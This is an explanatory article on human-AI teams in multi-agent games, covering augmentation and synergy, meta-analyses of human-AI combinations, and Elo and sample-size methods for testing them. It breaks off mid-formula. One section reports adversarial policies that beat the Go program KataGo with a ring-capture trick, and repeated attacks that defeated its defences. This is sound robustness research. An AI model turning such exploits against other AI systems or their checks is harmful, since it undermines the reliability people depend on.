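# Human-in-the-loop learning in multi-agent games: whether human and agent teams outperform either alone

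## Games, agents and the ways people join them

Human-in-the-loop learning in multi-agent games is a branch of AI research in which people help computer programs learn to play multiplayer games, and often play alongside those programs afterwards. The games range from chess and quiz contests to team video games and simulated air defence. The practical question is whether a person and a program do better together than either would alone. Researchers distinguish augmentation, where the team beats the person alone, from synergy, where the team beats both the person alone and the program alone.

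### Games with several players

A multi-agent game has two or more players whose choices jointly determine what happens. The standard formal version is the stochastic game, which Murphy's (2024) overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, defines by a set of players, a set of possible states, the actions open to each player, a rule giving the probability of each next state once everyone has acted, and a reward for each player. At each step, every player picks an action, the game moves to a new state, and each player receives a reward, a number that scores the step. In chess, nearly every reward is zero, and the last move brings 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In some games, such as poker, each player sees only part of the state, so teammates may know different things.

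Games differ in how the players' rewards relate to one another. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis on training game-playing agents, sets out the main cases. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or Go, the rewards add up to zero, so one player's gain is another's loss. In a purely cooperative game, all players receive the same reward. An example is Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards and give each other hints about them. A team-against-team game such as football combines the two, since teammates share one reward and the opposing team receives its negative. Some games fit none of these descriptions because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

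Whether a game has opponents affects how to measure a team. A Hanabi score depends on the team and the luck of the cards, while a football result depends as much on the opponents as on the team.

### Agents and how they learn

An agent is an AI program that observes a game and chooses actions in it. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, and may involve chance. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a policy by trial and error, guided only by rewards.

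Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. The winner of a round gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a tie gives both players 0. Suppose the opponent throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An agent that always throws paper then earns ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = ¼ per round on average. Always throwing rock earns 0, and always throwing scissors earns −¼. A learning agent does not know the opponent's habits at the start, so it tries all three throws and shifts its policy towards paper as it collects rewards.

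An agent's learned policy can fail when the opponent learns too. If the agent always throws paper, the opponent should switch to scissors, which makes paper the agent's worst choice. More generally, Murphy explains that each agent's environment includes the other players, so it keeps changing as they learn. Rock-paper-scissors has only one stable pair of policies, where neither player can gain by changing alone. In that pair, both players choose each throw at random with equal probability, and both earn 0 on average.

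In longer games, an action may lead to a reward only many steps later, so the agent tries to maximize a weighted sum of future rewards called the return, R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Later rewards count almost fully when γ is near 1 and very little when it is near 0.

Islam, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, built a team game of this longer kind, in which five drones defend an airport against an intruding drone. The defenders receive +1 if any of them neutralises the intruder and −1 if it enters the restricted zone. Because both rewards arrive only at the end, the researchers added a small reward at each step for closing the distance. Each drone's policy takes twelve numbers giving its position relative to the intruder and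 to the zone over the last three time steps, and chooses which of two ways to turn.

An agent that learns by trial and error needs a great many games and an opponent to play them against. In self-play, it plays against copies of itself, which improve as it does. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* credits the method with superhuman play in chess and Go. Self-play also worked in a team game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned the five-against-five video game Dota 2 without any records of human play. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. The past versions guard against the system forgetting how to beat earlier strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that meets only its newest copy can move from paper to scissors to rock and back to paper, forgetting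 each time how to beat the version before last.

In some games, agents reach a very high level through self-play, playing copies of themselves with no people involved. A person who joins the training or the match therefore has to add something that more self-play would not. But an agent whose only teammates have been copies of itself has had no practice working with a human.

### Help in training and help in play

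In human-in-the-loop learning, people supply demonstrations, corrections or feedback while the agent learns. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) lists the usual forms as preferences, demonstrations and corrective actions. In the drone game, a person would express a preference by watching two flights and picking the better one, demonstrate by flying the drone, or correct the agent by letting it fly and stepping in when it went wrong.

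Some writers use the term much more broadly. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) first describes human-in-the-loop work as intervening during training, in effect editing the reward while the agent learns. It then cites a view that all reinforcement learning has people in the loop, from the design of the problem to the release of the result. That view is reasonable as a description but can't be used for a test, because every agent would count as a product of human help, leaving no unaided agents for comparison.

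People also confuse human-in-the-loop systems with systems in which the program helps the person. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by who makes the decision. A system is human-in-the-loop if the AI decides and people guide or correct it, and AI-in-the-loop if a person decides with the AI's support. In the paper's example of AI-in-the-loop, a physician is about to prescribe oral steroids to a diabetic patient. The program points out the risk, and the physician may change the prescription or keep it because the patient is in acute pain. Natarajan and colleagues argue that the program's accuracy is a poor measure of such a system and that evaluators should measure how it affects the person's results. A chess player who consults an engine before choosing a move is also using an AI-in-the-loop system.

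The ways people join also differ in timing, a distinction separate from who has control. Help during training changes the policy and so affects every later match, while help during a match affects that match's result and may leave the policy unchanged. A single intervention can do both. *Training in Deployment* (2026) describes robots that handle objects, with a person taking over when needed and the robot receiving an updated policy after each episode in the same session. The takeover rescues the current attempt and improves the next one. An evaluator who pools all the attempts into one success rate cannot tell how much of it came from human help during the attempts and how much from a better agent.

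### Four arrangements

A human-agent team has at least one person and at least one agent, and their combined choices determine one side's result. People join such a team, or prepare an agent to play without them, in four main ways. The Codenames and Rocket League examples come from studies collected in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026), and the drone examples come from Islam and colleagues.

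- The agent advises and a person decides. In Codenames, a party game of one-word clues, a language model suggests clues and the human clue-giver uses or ignores them.
- A person supervises several agents and overrides them. In the airport game the five drones fly themselves, and an operator redirects any drone that is going wrong.
- People and agents fill separate places on one team. In Rocket League, a video game of football played with cars, a person drives one car and an agent drives another on the same side.
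- The agent acts alone after learning from people. The airport drones fly without an operator, using a policy that they learned partly from recordings of earlier human corrections.

In the last arrangement, the person and the agents do not play as a team, because the person's contribution ends before the match begins. The two drone examples come from a single paper by Islam and colleagues, and its numbers do not all describe the same arrangement. The learning curves, for instance, show how often the drones win when they follow their learned policy by themselves, even where the training data came from people.

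### The kinds of team that researchers have studied

Hughes and Habli, of the University of York, studied what experimenters mean by a "human-AI team". They searched three databases for papers from before April 2025 that used the phrase, and found 552 records. After screening, 53 papers remained, reporting 54 studies. They sorted the studies by four features that psychologists use to describe human teams: how far members depend on each other's work, whether their roles are interchangeable, who leads, and how information flows. Five combinations of these features each appeared at least three times.

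| Type of team | Studies | Members | How the work runs | Roles | Who leads | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One person, one AI | The AI acts first, then the person | Different | One member, normally the person | Naming the object in a picture |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more | Everyone works together | Different | Shared | Netrek, a space battle with one person and five to seven AI players |
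| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person, one AI | Back and forth | Different | One member, normally the person | Overcooked, a kitchen game |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person, one AI | Back and forth | Interchangeable | Shared | Rocket League with two cars |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more | Everyone works together | Interchangeable | Shared | Rocket League with three cars |

The other twelve studies had rarer combinations. In one, the drone experiment by Islam and colleagues, a single person directed a group of agents in a way that no other study in the collection did. In another, the Codenames study, the agent advised and the person decided, much as in the assistant type, but Hughes and Habli judged that either partner could have done the other's job.

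Hughes and Habli describe the most common design as one person with one AI, playing a game that the pair tries to win. That description combines separate counts, in which one person with one AI was the most frequent line-up (34 papers), team games were the most frequent task (16), and winning was the most frequent goal (20). In their list of studies, however, ten put one person and one AI into a team game, while twelve have one person and one AI classify things such as bird photographs or suspected deepfake videos. Some of the games in those ten studies, including Hanabi and Overcooked, have no opposing team. At least in this collection, then, far fewer than 53 papers report experiments on people and agents who compete as a team. Hughes and Habli acknowledge that their search would have missed work under other names, such as "human-agent teaming", and neither chess nor Diplomacy appears in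 their list.

### Why a finding may not carry over

Hughes and Habli think that a result from one type of team is unlikely to transfer to a very different type, and they use leadership as an example. In a two-car Rocket League team, either partner can take the ball, so researchers can learn something about how the two should share the lead. That finding does not apply when an AI proposes a label for a picture and a person always makes the final decision. Hughes and Habli classified how studies were set up but did not compare their results, so they give a reason to expect that findings will fail to transfer but did not measure whether they do.

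How people and agents are combined directly affects their chances of winning. An agent that makes a bad choice once in every ten moves does no harm as an adviser if the person spots the mistake and refuses the suggestion. As one of five drones, it does no harm if the operator is watching that drone and reacts in time, but Islam and colleagues cite research in which overseeing several agents raised people's workload and could hurt performance. As the driver of the second car, it makes the mistake in the match itself, and its human partner can only try to repair the damage. An experiment showing that people are good at rejecting bad advice would therefore predict little about the second car.

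Two studies of the same type can differ just as much. Hughes and Habli's assistant type includes experiments in which a person helps during the task by accepting or rejecting a suggested label. It also includes one in which a person trains an agent by giving positive or negative feedback on its behaviour in bowling, a maze and hide-and-seek. The four features do not record this difference between help during the task and training.

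The meaning of "better than the person alone" depends on the type of team. In assistant teams, the person could do the whole task unaided, so an experimenter can remove the AI and measure performance again. In forced-dependency teams, one partner typically lacks an action or a piece of information that the other has. Without the AI, the person may be unable to finish the task, in which case almost any working partner would look like an improvement.

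## Deciding what the team has to beat

Testing a human-agent team requires results for the person playing alone (H), the agent playing alone (A) and the two playing together (T). Augmentation is the team's gain over the person alone, T − H. Synergy is the team's gain over whichever of the two does better alone, T − max(H, A). *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of 84 recent groups of chess studies, uses these formulas for both measures.

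Suppose the person wins 45% of games alone, the agent wins 60% alone, and the team wins 55%. Augmentation, the team's gain over the person alone, is 55 − 45 = 10 percentage points. Synergy, the team's gain over the better of the two alone, is 55 − 60 = −5 points. The person wins more often with the agent's help, but entering the agent alone gives the best chance of winning.

Experimenters need to test the agent alone to tell whether there is synergy. If the person wins 45% of games and the team wins 55%, synergy is +5 percentage points when the agent wins 50% and −35 when it wins 90%. Ciancarini and Pareschi found only seven groups of chess studies that evaluated how well people and engines complement each other. They did not separate gains over the person from gains over the better party in their coding, so some of the seven may have measured only augmentation.

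Some experiments have no meaningful result for the agent alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe one in which four elite grandmasters studied concepts that researchers had extracted from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and then performed better than before without its help. The experiment measured how much the grandmasters had learned, and AlphaZero has no score on that measure, so an experiment like this can show augmentation but not synergy.

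### Making the comparison fair

H and A depend on which person and agent the experimenter picks, which opponents they face and what resources they have. Each choice can create an apparent gain or hide a real one.

The choice of which agent to compare the team with matters most when several are available. In the trivia tournament that *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes, each human team drafted two AI teammates before a round, and no two teams could draft the same agent, so at most one team could have the strongest. Suppose three agents answer 50%, 60% and 70% of questions correctly, and a person with the 60% agent reaches 65%. The team scores 5 points above its own agent and 5 below the best one. The first difference measures what the person added to that agent. The second is the one to use when deciding whether to use the team at all, provided the best agent is available. The average agent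 is a poor baseline for either purpose. If a person with the 70% agent reached 65%, the team would score 5 points above the average agent even though the person had lowered their own agent's score by 5.

Averaging over people can mislead in a similar way. Suppose one player wins 40% of games alone, another wins 70%, and the agent wins 60%. The better party in each human-agent pair wins 60% and 70%, an average of 65%, so teams that average 62% fall 3 points short. Averaging the two players first gives 55%, which makes the agent look like the better party and the same teams appear to show 2 points of synergy.

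All three also need to face the same opponents. The table uses invented win rates that average to the first example's 45%, 60% and 55% when half the opponents are amateurs and half are experts.

| | Against amateurs | Against experts | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Agent alone | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Team | 70% | 40% | 55% |

The team does worse than the agent against amateurs and no better against experts. But if the person and the agent play the mixed field while the team meets only amateurs, the team's 70% appears to beat the person by 25 points and the agent by 10. If the team meets only experts, its 40% is lower than the person's score on the mixed field, even though the person does better with the agent's help than alone against the same opponents.

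Differences in thinking time and hardware can also skew the comparison. A chess engine generally plays better when it searches for longer or runs on a faster machine. If a team takes ten minutes over a move with its engine running throughout, while the engine alone gets one minute, the experimenter will credit the person with the effect of nine extra minutes of search. Ciancarini and Pareschi mention freestyle chess, in which teams may consult several engines, so a single engine would be too weak a baseline for such a team. Equal time can also put the team at a disadvantage, because a person needs time to read and judge a suggestion. The sensible limit is the one the real contest would impose, applied to the team, the person alone and the engine alone.

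A team can outperform each of its members simply because it has more players. Suppose three quiz players each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which comes to about 78%. One person and two agents could therefore beat each member by 8 percentage points even if mixing people with agents had no special benefit, since three people with equally independent errors would do just as well. Three copies of one agent that always gave the same answer would stay at 70%.

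People and agents may make less similar errors than members of an all-human or all-agent group. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone because the two made systematically different errors that cancelled out. Groups with several people and several AI systems did best. Diagnosis is not a game, but the result gives some reason to expect a benefit from mixed teams and to compare them with teams of the same size. When a person and an agent each drive a car on the same side, the fair baselines are two people and two agents, though experimenters can also replace one driver at a time.

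### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) is the largest early attempt to pool such comparisons. The researchers searched three databases for papers from January 2020 to June 2023 and found 5,126. They kept the 74 that reported numerical results for the person alone, the AI alone and the combination. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, since many experiments tested several conditions.

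The experiments used different scores, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each difference to Hedges' g. Hedges' g divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary, and corrects the result for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The combination beat the person alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but fell short of the better party by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

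Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), also compares the combination with the AI alone. The combination did better by 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.03 to 0.62. On average, then, teams beat people, probably beat the AI, and still lost to the better of the two. This can happen when the better party differs between experiments. Suppose the person scores 80, the AI 40 and the team 75 in one experiment, and the person scores 50, the AI 80 and the team 75 in another. The team's average of 75 is above the person's 65 and the AI's 60, but the team lost by 5 to the better party both times. An evaluator therefore has to identify the better party within each experiment before averaging.

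The average also conceals large differences between kinds of experiment:

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Team against the better party, g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

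Participants in a decision task choose from a set of options or give a number, while those in a creation task produce something open-ended, such as a text. The gain in creation tasks could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone made a bigger difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI on two tasks but got opposite results. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. When identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better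 at judging when to trust the AI, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort decisions by whether the person, the AI and the final answer were right. Suppose a person gets 45 of 100 quiz questions right and an agent gets 60. Both are right on 30, only the person on 15, only the agent on 30, and neither on 25. If the team keeps the answers they agree on and always picks the right answer when only one of them has it, it scores 30 + 15 + 30 = 75. If it picks correctly on only 10 of the person's 15 and 15 of the agent's 30, it scores 55. That is 5 fewer than the agent alone, because the team gained 10 right answers from the person and lost 15 of the agent's.

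A team of this kind beats the agent only if it gains more from the person's correct answers than it loses by rejecting the agent's correct ones. If the agent is right on 90 of 100 questions, the person can correct at most 10 answers and spoil up to 90. Ciancarini and Pareschi make the same point about chess, where a person has few chances to improve a much stronger engine's move and many chances to make it worse. Campagner and colleagues, drawing on seven clinical case studies, describe a "dominance trap", in which a large AI advantage can make people less likely to correct the AI's errors.

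The combination can still beat the better party. It did so in 140 (44%) of the 315 effect sizes that the preprint plots from decision tasks scored by accuracy. Some of those gains will be due to chance, but Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in synergy reflects something other than sampling error, so the average is a poor forecast for any single team.

Only three of the 106 experiments divided the task in advance. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI program classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person and left the rest to a person. Together they reached 84% accuracy, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. The four effect sizes from the three experiments averaged 0.22 but were too few to establish a gain.

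### Later analyses

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and argued that most had given people little chance to learn. The typical study had one session, no practice and 30 trials (the median), and did not tell participants whether their answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with this feedback.

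Average synergy was 0.12 in studies that gave participants feedback and −0.17 in studies that did not. The difference was larger where the AI also explained its suggestions, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Berger and colleagues interpret this as a sign that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. The evidence is suggestive at best. The interval for explanations with feedback ran from −0.18 to 0.48, and no experiment had varied whether participants received feedback, so the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways.

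In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their meta-analysis with a much larger body of evidence on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data. The new analysis covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier one. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

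The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because the other studies didn't measure how the AI performed alone. Removing outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. An automated review can also misread papers. The researchers checked 30 papers themselves at each stage. A second AI system, from a different developer, agreed with 83% of the decisions on which full papers to include, and found no wrong averages or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose data it checked. Even so, two nearly separate sets of studies, using different kinds of AI, showed the same pattern, which makes it hard to dismiss the 2024 result as specific to older systems.

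*AutoAnalysis* also found more augmentation and synergy when people and AI handled different parts of the task, which is consistent with the small positive average from 2024. The studies with divided work may have differed in other ways, so this finding too needs to be tested experimentally.

### How much this says about games

The 2024 sample was mostly not about games. Berger and colleagues say its tasks included image classification, house-price prediction and code writing. Choosing a chess move with an engine's advice is fairly close to the typical experiment, since the person picks from a fixed set of options and makes the final decision. If the engine is much stronger than the player, the 2024 results suggest augmentation without synergy. Writing a clue in Codenames is closer to a creation task, for which the sample had only 34 effect sizes. Nothing in the sample obviously resembles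 a person and an agent driving two cars at once. The sample also excluded games in which one partner lacks a necessary action or piece of information, because each party had to be able to do the task alone.

Winning a match also differs from getting a high proportion of answers right. Misclassifying a photograph usually loses one point, whereas one bad chess move can lose a game after forty good ones. A team could choose the better move more often than its engine and still win fewer games, if its rare mistakes were worse.

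Berger and colleagues' findings give some reason to expect better results in games, because players often practise for years and find out whether they won. But they also warn that people learn poorly from delayed or noisy feedback, and a player who loses a match can't tell from the result which piece of advice was to blame. It is unclear which effect is larger. The meta-analyses are best used as a starting expectation for games, and as a strong reason to distrust any claim of synergy from an experiment that did not test the agent alone.

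### When a team that loses to its agent is still worth having

Synergy is the right standard when the agent could play alone and only the result matters. Vaccaro and colleagues note that full automation is sometimes impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons. If a person must remain responsible for an air-defence decision, for example, the agent can't be used alone, however well it scores. The choice is then whether to give the person the agent's help, so augmentation is the right measure. In the first example, the team's extra 10 points would be worth having.

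Average scores can also miss what a person contributes. An anonymous reviewer of the 2024 paper argued in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that people supervise algorithms in high-stakes work because of rare errors, and that a failure rate of even 0.1% can cripple a software system. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that the point was important and suggested scores that weight errors by how serious they are. But their pooled results still use the measures the original experiments reported.

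Counting accidents as well as wins can change whether the team beats the drones alone. Suppose drones flying by themselves win 60 of 100 games but hit a friendly aircraft in two, while drones with an operator win 55 and hit none. If each accident counts as ten lost wins, the drones alone score 60 − 20 = 40 and the team scores 55. The evaluator should fix the weight before seeing the results, and must run enough games to observe accidents this rare. The evaluator must also test whether the operator prevents them, because an operator who approves everything the drones propose prevents none.

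Even when a person must be involved, their role can vary. An operator might choose every manoeuvre, approve each one, or step in only to prevent an accident. If the rules allow all three, the evaluator should test each as a separate team. When the agent is much stronger than the person, the best team may be the one in which the person intervenes least.

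## Scoring the matches and testing the difference

The person alone, the agent alone and the team each need a score. The simplest is the win rate, the share of games won, but it treats draws the same as losses. A chess player with 30 wins, 60 draws and 10 losses has a win rate of 30%, and so does one with 30 wins and 70 losses. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) simulated human-machine chess teams and counted a draw as half a win. Their score is (wins + ½ × draws) ÷ games, which gives the first player 60% and the second 30%.

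In games with points, experimenters can also record the point margin, which is a side's points minus its opponent's. The margin separates narrow wins from easy ones, but winning matters more, and a team can win most of its games with a negative average margin. For example, a team that wins two games by one point and loses a third by ten has an average margin of about −2.7.

### Ratings

A score depends on who the opponents were. Rating systems try to remove that dependence by giving each player a number, so that the gap between two numbers predicts how their games will go. In the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

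E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Solving for D turns a score s into a rating difference:

D = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)).

A score of 55% gives 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45), or about 35 points. The international chess federation's conversion table gives 36 points for the same score (FIDE, 2023).

The Bradley–Terry model is the same idea on a different scale. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) describes it as a model in which each player i has a fixed strength θᵢ and beats player j with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). One unit of strength equals about 174 Elo points. Elo's system estimates these strengths by adding K × (result − expected score) to a player's rating after each game. FIDE sets K at 20 for most established players rated below 2400. At K = 20, a player with an expected score of 0.55 gains 9 points for a win, loses 1 for a draw and loses 11 for a loss.

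Updating ratings after each game suits a league whose players improve over the years. In an experiment, however, it makes the final ratings depend on the order of the games, so it is better to fit all the games at once. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) does this for a team combat game, using a version of the model that also gives the probability of a draw.

The same gain in score can produce different gains in Elo. Going from 50% to 55% adds 35 Elo points, while going from 90% to 95% adds 130. In the earlier example, the scores of 45% for the person, 60% for the agent and 55% for the team become ratings of −35, +70 and +35 relative to their opponents. The team is 70 points better than the person and 35 worse than the agent, so it ranks between them on both scales. But when two teams start from different levels, the choice of scale can change which one appears to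 have gained more.

### How many games the test needs

Chance alone moves a score by several percentage points over a hundred games. Planners usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist, and ask for 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that does. For two win rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives the number of games needed in each condition as

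n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

For a comparison of 55% with 50%, the numerator is 3.913 and the denominator is 0.0025, so n is about 1,565. This number is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference.

| Win rates to tell apart | Elo difference | Games per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 52% and 50% | 14 | about 9,800 |
| 55% and 50% | 35 | about 1,565 |
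| 60% and 50% | 70 | about 390 |
| 70% and 50% | 147 | about 93 |

Running this many matches is difficult when people are playing. A match between people and agents in MARL-BattleGrounds takes about an hour, so 1,565 matches would take one person most of a working year. Small experiments leave the win rate very uncertain. An expert playing beside agents in that game won two matches out of three. The 95% interval for the underlying win rate runs from about 21% to 94% by the commonly used Wilson method, and from 9% to 99% by the more cautious Clopper–Pearson method, so the team could be much worse or much better than its opponent.

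Three things can reduce the number of games needed. First, an agent can play thousands of games against other programs overnight, which measures its own score almost exactly. The team then needs about 780 games, half as many, to tell its 55% from the agent's 50%. Second, point margins carry more information than wins and losses. If they follow a bell curve, detecting the same difference in strength takes about 1,000 games per condition instead of 1,565. Third, draws make results less variable. When half of all games end in draws, about half as many games will detect the same five-point difference in score. But draws also tend to bring the two scores closer together, which offsets part of this reduction.

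Stopping a test as soon as the result looks significant saves games but makes a false positive more likely, because each look at the data is another chance for one. Sequential tests account for repeated looks. The simplest kind compares the probability of the results so far if the true score is 55% with their probability if it is 50%. With a 5% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate, the experimenter accepts the gain once the results are 16 times as probable under 55%, and rejects it once they are 4.75 times as probable under 50%. *Fishtest Mathematics* describes a more general version, which the developers of the chess engine Stockfish use to test proposed changes.

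Testing for synergy requires a further precaution because the baseline is the better of two measured scores. Suppose the person and the agent both have a true win rate of 50% and play 100 games each. One will usually come out ahead by luck, and the higher score will average nearly 53%. A team with a true win rate of 53% would then seem to gain nothing. The remedy is to test the team's score against the person's and the agent's separately, and to claim synergy only if the team beats both. If the team's true win rate is 55% and the other two are at 50%, 1,565 games per condition give an 80% chance of passing each test, but only between a 60% and 80% chance of passing both.

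### Pairing games and counting players

In chess, White moves first and has an advantage. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* compared predicted and actual results in a large database of tournament games and found the advantage comparable to 35 rating points. A team that always had White would therefore score about 55% against an equal opponent, a gain as large as the difference that 1,565 games per condition could detect. To correct for this, researchers usually play each starting position twice with sides swapped. Shoresh and Loewenstein did this with 500 chess openings, for 1,000 games in all. Similarly, paired games in Hawili and colleagues' tournament share a random seed, and the teams exchange ends.

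Swapping sides removes the bias, and scoring the two games as a unit also reduces the noise. If an opening is so good for White that White always wins, single games look like coin flips, but every pair ends 1–1, with no variation. Stockfish's developers sort pairs into five outcomes, from two losses to two wins, and report needing substantially fewer games than when they count games singly. The reduction is modest for ordinary openings. *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* (Laskos, 2019) measured 9% to 12% less variance in engine games, which would reduce 1,565 games to about 1,400.

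Experimenters can also pair games across conditions by giving the team, the person and the agent the same starting positions. If results from the same position have correlation r, the number of games needed is multiplied by about 1 − r. A correlation of 0.3 would reduce 1,565 games to about 1,100. A person who plays a position twice may remember it, so the two attempts should use different people or closely matched positions.

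Having the same people play both alone and with the agent removes another source of noise, since a strong player is strong in both conditions. It also introduces an order effect. If everyone plays alone first, they will have had more practice by the time the agent joins them, and may also be more tired, so half of the players should start with the agent.

Games played by the same person are not independent, and treating them as independent is probably the easiest way to overstate a result. Suppose 20 people each play 80 games with the agent's help, and their true win rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Then 5% of the variation in results comes from differences between people. The standard correction divides the number of games by 1 + (games per person − 1) × 0.05, which is 4.95 here. The 1,600 games therefore provide as much information about people in general as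 323 games by 323 different people would.

Comparing each person with themselves cancels differences in skill, but people also differ in how much they gain from an agent. If the average gain is 5 points with a standard deviation of 10, then 20 people give a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 9.7 points, even if each plays enough games to eliminate the effect of luck. Beyond some point, only adding more people will narrow the interval. Results from a single expert, however many games they play, can show that synergy is possible for that expert but little about anyone else.

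### Why one opponent is not enough

Opponents are a sample too, and a result against one may not hold against another. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available. Their program learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query that copy to predict its replies. Trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of games against a version searching deeply enough to be superhuman, but it lost to amateur players. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

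By the Elo formula, a 97% score puts the attacker about 600 points above KataGo. KataGo beats every human professional, but amateurs beat the attacker, so no single Elo scale can accurately rank the attacker, KataGo and human players. An evaluator who had tested the attacker only against KataGo would have ranked it as the best Go player in the world.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-built examples of the trap, alternating many rounds of attack and defence, and replacing its type of neural network. The first defended version never lost to the original attacker, but after further training against that version, the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variant of the same trick. Against the second, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, although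 it did worse when the defender searched more deeply. The third version was still open to ring attacks. Each time, a good record against known opponents poorly predicted results against the next one.

Human players can easily learn to defend against the ring attack. A person supervising KataGo might therefore help a great deal against an opponent that uses it and not at all against ordinary ones, and any finding of synergy would then depend entirely on the opponent. Opponents that weren't designed to exploit an agent can also give misleading results. Hawili and colleagues cite a football simulation in which an agent trained against a frozen earlier agent learned to beat it, but played poorly against the game's built-in opponent.

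Adding opponents helps, but the results then depend on which opponents are added. In a field of three players, where one always throws rock, one paper and one scissors, each wins one match and loses one, so they are level. If a second scissors player joins, rock wins two of its three matches, paper wins one, and each scissors player wins one and draws one. Rock now ranks first, although nobody has changed how they play. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) lists this sensitivity to copies among the known faults of Elo. It also describes Nash averaging, an alternative for two-player zero-sum games that weights opponents by how often they would appear in a balanced mixture of strategies, so that copies share one weight between them. A team test should therefore avoid filling the field with near-identical versions of one program.

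Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model, which Elo assumes, on eight sets of real results, including chess, Go, tennis and StarCraft, and rejected it on every one. Elo still predicted results better than more flexible systems in most of them. They attribute this to sparse data, since StarCraft players, for example, had only about 39 games each, too few to fit a more complex model. In Hearthstone, where 27 entrants averaged over 4,600 games, the flexible systems did better. Experiments on human-agent teams usually resemble the Hearthstone data, with few entrants and many games per entrant, so they lose little by reporting the score against each opponent separately. A single rating is a convenient summary to include with those scores.

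### Separating the person's contribution from the agent's

A difference in average scores measures how much a team gained, but not whether some people are better partners than others. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, study this question with a statistical model borrowed from educational testing. Their main data come from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine while chatting with a language model, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

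The model gives each person two abilities. Person i, working alone, answers question j correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)),

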